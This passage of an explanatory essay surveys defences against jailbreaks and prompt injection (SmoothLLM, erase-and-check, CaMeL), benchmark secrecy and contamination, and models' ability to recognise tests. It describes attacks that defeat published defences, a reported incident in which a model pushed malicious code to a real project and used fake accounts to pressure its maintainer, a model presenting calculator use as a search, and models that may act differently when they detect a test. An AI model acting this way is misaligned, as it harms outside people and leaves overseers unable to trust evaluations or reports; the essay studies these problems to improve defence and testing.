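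Models may also repeat their secrets when asked. Llama 3.3 revealed its marker in all 30 of Dorzhiev and Liu's direct-request tests, whether the marker was fresh or from the list. A detector may miss such requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that DataSentinel flagged only 38.3% of attempts to extract a hidden system prompt.

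A leaked marker expires with the request, but a developer whose filter leaks has to build and test a new one. Kerckhoffs warned armies about this situation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Secrecy still forces attackers to experiment, which takes time and may attract attention, so it is worth adding to a safeguard that already works without it.

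### Voting among altered prompts

Some defences for text come with a certificate, as randomized smoothing does for images. The best known is SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. If at least half of the answers are harmless, it returns one of those.

Let α be the probability that the model gives a harmless answer to one altered copy. The defence then succeeds with probability

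Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 80%, it succeeds 99.4% of the time. But if α is 40%, it succeeds only 37% of the time, which is slightly worse than using a single copy. The certificate is therefore useful only if random changes usually ruin the attack.

SmoothLLM's designers assumed that the attacker appends a string to a harmful request, and that changing any k or more characters of this string always makes the attack fail. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that the second assumption rarely holds. In its tests on Llama 2, the success rate of one type of attack fell gradually as more characters changed. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 15% after two changes and 4.4% after six, then levels off at 1.3%.

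They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. A company that accepts ε = 5% would set k to 6 for this attack. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but ε comes from measurements of known attacks. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images, SmoothLLM's certificate covers only attacks that are fragile enough, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can look for a less fragile one.

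### Erasing what the attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents *erase-and-check*, a method that does not assume attacks are fragile. It runs a safety filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If the filter flags a harmful request, erase-and-check still blocks that request when an attacker appends any sequence of up to d tokens to disguise it, because one of the shortened versions it checks is the original request. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on undisguised requests. This was 92% with a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% on 120 test requests with a smaller, specially trained filter.

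The method can also cover tokens added in other places, but the number of versions grows quickly. For a 40-token prompt that may contain up to 20 added tokens, the numbers are:

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

With the smaller filter, checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. More checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With the Llama 2 filter, the method let through 97% of harmless prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

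The certified version uses no random numbers, so an attacker can know everything about it. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This still caught more than 90% of the attacks they tested, but it has no certificate, because the sample may miss the one version that the filter is certain to flag.

### Masking random tokens

Erase-and-check covers tokens that an attacker adds, but not ones they replace. Chen and colleagues studied a filter that can certify against replacements. It makes many copies of a prompt and masks each token in each copy with probability β. Suppose the filter flags a share p of the copies, and the attacker then replaces d tokens. A copy hides all of them with probability β^d, in which case it looks the same as before. In the worst case, the filter misses all the other copies, so the share it flags is at least

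p − (1 − β^d).

If β is 10% and p is 99.5%, this guarantees very little:

| Tokens replaced | Copies that hide all of them | Lowest possible share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0% |

A majority vote can't guarantee anything once a single token has been replaced. Chen and colleagues therefore block a prompt if the filter flags more than about one in 22,000 of its masked copies. With GPT-4o as the filter, they could then certify against two replaced tokens on average. In other tests, raising the threshold to 10% or 50% reduced that average to zero. Such a low threshold could cause many false alarms unless the filter almost never flags a masked copy of a harmless prompt. It also requires a lot of computation, and Chen and colleagues used a million copies of each prompt.

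Masking more tokens would hide the attacker's changes more often. With β at 90%, one replacement would lower the guaranteed share by only 10 percentage points, but the filter would have to detect a harmful request from about a tenth of its tokens.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger certificates for a system that keeps 70% of the tokens, but these contain an error. A replaced token would appear in 70% of the copies, which is enough to change a majority vote. If ρ is the probability that a copy contains no replaced tokens, the proof requires the winner's lead to exceed 2 − 2ρ, while the stated theorem requires only 1 − 2ρ. For one replacement, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 140%, which is impossible. In testing, the method reduced the success rate of one known attack from 84.2% to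 1.2%, but this does not establish a guarantee.

### Why sentences are harder than pictures

Noise suits images because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. A person can recognise a bird in a grainy photograph, but may not understand a sentence with a few words missing. *CluCERT* (2025) objects that random masking disrupts both grammar and meaning. Pixel values also change gradually, so the noisy copies of two similar images overlap a great deal. Tokens have no such gradual changes, so when one is replaced, only the masked copies that hide it stay the same.

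A more basic problem is that the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Replacing "poison" with "photograph" makes "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" harmless. Yet "What would make the animal next door fatally ill?" means almost the same as the original and shares hardly any words with it. A certificate for two replaced tokens therefore guarantees that the filter treats the harmless question like the original, which it shouldn't, and guarantees nothing about the paraphrase.

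Chen and colleagues estimated this limit by marking the words that made each test request harmful. On average, a request was certain to stay harmful only if no more than 2.12 tokens changed, barely above the 2.02 the researchers could certify in their best case. Better mathematics therefore can't extend this type of certificate much further for short requests, at least if the filter is meant to let harmless ones through.

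*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences against 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources. SmoothLLM's random changes made some of these attacks more successful, and erasing more tokens made no difference to erase-and-check. A filter that looks for improbable text flagged none of 3,000 test records. It was designed for attacks that contain gibberish, but these prompts read like ordinary requests. The prompts' writers hadn't adapted them to any of the defences.

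Other recent certificates also depend on assumptions about the attack. The bound in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) holds only if the probability of a refusal changes smoothly as more of the prompt changes. *SMSR* (2026) protects AI assistants that keep notes from earlier sessions, and assumes that the attacker controls only a limited number of notes. This seems a more natural limit than a number of words, because rewording a hostile note doesn't increase the number of notes.

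### What a thousand tries can do

Rare failures add up in any defence that attackers can retry. A safeguard that fails independently on 0.1% of tries has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries.

Language models usually pick their words at random, so an attacker can get a new response by sending the same request again. SmoothLLM's random changes to the request add more variation between attempts. Fixing the random seed would make exact repeats useless, as Lucas and colleagues found with images, but a slightly different request could still give a different result.

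The most direct way to limit this is to limit the number of tries. Suppose a provider bans an account with probability b after each failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the attacker succeeds before being banned with probability

s / (s + (1 − s)b).

With s = 0.1%, this gives:

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Success before a ban | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
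| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 9% | 11 |
| 10% | 1% | 101 |

Detecting one failed attack in ten is therefore very useful if accounts are hard to get. An attacker who can open a hundred free accounts in an afternoon still has a good chance of succeeding. The provider must also avoid banning people who ask innocent questions about dangerous subjects.

Bans don't help against every attacker. Pratap and colleagues point out that models running on people's own computers lack the moderation and abuse detection of online services, so their users can try attacks as often as they like. Bans also don't help against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. An attacker who sends the same hostile email to 1,000 people gets 1,000 tries without having an account with the AI company.

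### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Certified defences against prompt injection are still limited, according to *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026). Hines and colleagues suggest a different approach from the history of telephones. Early networks sent control signals over the same line as the conversation, and people learned to make free long-distance calls by imitating the tones. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do the same inside current language models.

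CaMeL, a design from 2025, does something similar outside the model. It turns the user's request into a short program before any untrusted text can affect the plan. If a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice, the program might open the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A hostile invoice can't add a step that forwards the user's emails, because the program doesn't take its steps from the invoice.

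The invoice can still contain a false account number, so CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before using a tool. Here, the policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has approved.

This protection needs no secret or random draw. If the program and policies are correct, an injection can't add a forbidden step, no matter how many times an attacker tries. This holds even if the model that reads the invoice treats everything in it as true.

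The main drawback is reduced flexibility. An assistant can't plan every step in advance if the user asks it to do whatever an email requests. The developer or user would have to approve new steps as they come up, and someone has to write policies that block harmful actions without blocking useful ones. Choudhary and colleagues note that such systems may give up some functionality for strong guarantees. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

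CaMeL also offers little protection against jailbreaks. It assumes that the user's request is legitimate, while in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

### What a fast filter cannot detect

Providers often want a filter that is much smaller and faster than the model it protects, so that checking each prompt takes little compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that such filters cannot always work. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of hostile prompts that can make some language model produce harmful output, and no filter running significantly faster than that model can tell the two sources apart.

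The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but take a fixed, fairly large amount of computation to solve. If a puzzle takes one second to solve, a model that spends ten seconds on an answer can solve it, but a filter that has only a tenth of a second can't. The filter is like an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message, except that here the secrecy benefits the attacker.

The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that such puzzles exist. It also shows only that some model has this weakness, so a fast filter might still work well for a particular model in everyday use. And it doesn't rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model, although checking every prompt that way could roughly double the computation needed for an answer.

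## Secret and freshly drawn tests of AI models

Because filters and other safeguards miss some attacks, developers also want to know before release how a model itself will behave. They often measure this with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and a way of scoring the answers. A benchmark may measure ability, such as fixing software, or conduct, such as refusing to help with a crime.

A benchmark loses its value if the model has trained on it. A model that has memorised the answers to 500 programming problems can score well without being good at programming, and one that has learned to refuse 500 particular requests may still agree to a new one. Many test authors therefore keep their questions private.

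### How a private test wears out

A private test set must stay secret for as long as it is in use, because each new model gets the same questions. If the questions leak, scores from before the leak remain valid, but nobody can fully trust the score of any model trained afterwards.

Each use also exposes the questions a little. Many models run only on their developer's computers, so an outside examiner has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them.

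Even the scores leak information. Suppose a developer who never sees the questions tests 20 versions of a model on a private set of 100, and each version would answer 70% of such questions correctly in the long run. Luck typically moves a score on 100 questions by 4 or 5 points. If each version's luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average. A developer who releases that version and reports its score overstates its ability by about 9 points.

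Keeping only some of a benchmark's questions private may not be enough to protect the test. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studies training data that contains reworded copies of test questions, which a search for the exact wording would miss. It also examines whether training on copies of some questions raises scores on others from the same benchmark. If it does, training on the public questions can raise a model's score on the private ones.

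### A benchmark that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source software projects. For each bug, the model gets a description and the code as it was before the repair. It passes if its own repair satisfies automatic checks that it can't see.

OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and developers widely used it to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it, for two reasons. First, OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including many checks that rejected correct repairs. Second, models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

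The flaws helped reveal the training problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a particular name that the task description didn't give. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name.

OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. These results don't show how much memorization raised each model's score, but they make small differences between the scores hard to interpret.

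OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. But OpenAI's *separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented these mistakes, and fewer people would have been able to find them. OpenAI also invests in privately written tests that experts grade by hand, an approach it calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

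### Marker strings

Test authors can also put a unique string of characters, called a *canary string*, in their files and ask developers not to train on any document that contains it. Unlike the canary that guards a return address in memory, this string isn't secret.

The best-known canary string belongs to a benchmark called BIG-bench, and other test authors copied it into their own files. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, it's unclear whether this has kept test questions out of training data. GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could all reproduce the string, as could the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google doesn't filter its data by the string. A model that can reproduce the string wasn't necessarily trained on the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about testing. But the model's developer evidently didn't remove every document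 that contains the string.

A marker can also help detect a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026) publishes a marker in its public files and attaches the same one to every private question. The marker's random part has 24 bits, so a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. If a model reproduces the marker although its developers never had access to the public files, the benchmark's maintainers conclude that the private questions have leaked. A separate marker for the private questions would be safer, since copies of a public file can turn up anywhere. Either way, the marker won't reveal a leak if someone copies the questions without it.

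### Freezing the model first

An examiner can avoid keeping a lasting secret by drawing the test after the model is final. As in an audit, the developer first commits to the model by publishing a hash of its weights.

The examiner might then use a published generator. For example, a test of honesty could combine 1,000 customer problems, 200 company policies and 50 reasons to mislead the customer, which gives 10 million scenarios. The developer may know all three lists and train on as many scenarios as it likes. If the model behaves honestly in a fresh random sample, it has learned to behave honestly in scenarios of this kind, and it doesn't matter how. This is a public-distribution guarantee, and it would be much weaker if the generator had only 500 scenarios, because the model could memorise them all.

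Alternatively, people can write new questions after the model is frozen. These can cover more varied situations than generated questions, but they take more work, and it's harder to say what range of situations they represent. With either method, the examiner can publish the questions after the test, as long as the next model gets new ones.

### What a clean result supports

If a model fails a fraction p of the tests that a generator can produce, about 3/p independent tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, as in the charity's audit. Conversely, if the model passes all of n independent tests, the examiner can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n.

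If the model passes all n tests, the examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n:

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Even 0.1% may be too high for a popular model, since it could mean up to 1,000 failures per million conversations.

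The examiner has to count every attempt. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests by luck. If the developer may make a trivial change and ask for a new draw whenever the model fails, the model has a 64% chance of passing all 3,000 tests at least once in 20 attempts.

Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that one must ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Likewise, if the grader in a test of an AI model notices only half of all failures, 3,000 clean results support a bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, not 0.1%.

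The bound is also an average over the distribution the tests are drawn from. An attacker who searches for the worst possible prompt isn't drawing from that distribution, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the model resists jailbreaks.

### When real use differs from the tests

For ordinary users, the bound carries over only if real use resembles the tests. Suppose no kind of conversation is more than c times as common in real use as in the tests, and the model fails equally often on each kind in both. Then

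failure rate in real use ≤ c × failure rate in the tests.

If programming makes up 10% of the tests but 50% of real use, and nothing else is more underrepresented, c is 5. A bound of 0.1% in the tests then becomes 0.5% in real use. If people use the model for something that the tests don't include at all, there is no bound.

A model that can tell tests from real use may break this condition even if the subjects match perfectly, because it may behave differently in the two. The model is then the attacker, and keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because it can detect a difference between the two distributions without having seen any of the questions before.

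In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. The model labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI's private tests were as easy to recognise as public ones.

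If a model can recognise 98.9% of 3,000 tests, only about 33 look like real use. Passing all 33 supports an upper bound of about 9% on the failure rate. If the model might behave differently when it recognises a test, the other 2,967 results provide almost no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. This is the worst case, because a model may recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway.

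### How well models recognise tests

Researchers often score how well a model recognises tests by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in a 2025 study by Joe Needham and others scored 0.83, and 0.95 on tasks where it acted as an agent. In its own tests, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognise tests better.

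These scores depend on how researchers ask the question and which real conversations they use for comparison, so small differences between models mean little. They also show whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it notices one by itself. Counting how often a model mentions being tested can undercount how often it notices, because it may notice without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models and found that all of them represent test prompts and real prompts differently.

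References to being tested have also become more common in models' outputs. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning referred to being tested in up to a third of runs on scheming tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

### The replays of a real incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

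In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the institute's simulated replays of the incident and tests in 100 similar scenarios. In those scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. The researchers therefore can't say whether the large apparent improvement means the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

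Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real. But models can be wrong about this. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even if the model says nothing is real.

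### Asking for the same conduct either way

One response is to accept that models will recognise tests, and to train them to behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude. It is hard to verify because any check is itself a test.

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it is aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers can estimate the effect by suppressing the internal signal of awareness and repeating the test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering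 this signal changed safety-related behaviour. Outside examiners usually can't do this with the leading commercial models because they have no access to the models' internals.

### Making simulated tests more realistic

Examiners can also try to remove the differences between tests and real use. Many tests of conduct use one language model to play the user and the surrounding software. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had this simulator draft several versions of each step, revise them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and keep the most realistic one. They then showed another copy one test and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the copy would pick the test half the time.

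| Model under test | Ordinary simulation wins | Revised simulation wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The revised tests are still easy to recognise, especially for the last two models. They also drift from what the examiner meant to test and need much more computation. With a similar amount, the simulator could run for 235 turns instead of 30, which exposed more bad conduct but in less realistic conversations.

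Realism also changed the test results. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when asked openly for something harmful, but more often went along when the harm was part of routine work.

### Building tests from real use

Williams and colleagues instead start from real conversations with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 identified these conversations as tests about as rarely as it misidentified real use as a test. The two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of each other on all three measures of test awareness.

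They used the method to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release, then checked the forecasts against real use. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of harmful content where they could compare it with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

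The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was for replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what people asked.

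The main difficulty in testing a model as an agent is the software it uses, because an unreleased model can't safely work on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the software's responses. When that model had access to the original transcript, the code, past responses and read-only network services, its imitations fooled a GPT-5.4 judge 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them. The judge saw only two possible endings to the same real conversation, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the table above.

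Only developers have recent conversations on this scale. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own data. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. And if a developer trains new models on its users' conversations, it again has to keep the test secret, by leaving the test conversations out of the training data.

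Simulations are likely to miss very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which could reduce the number needed. But this method can't find a failure that no earlier conversation would trigger.
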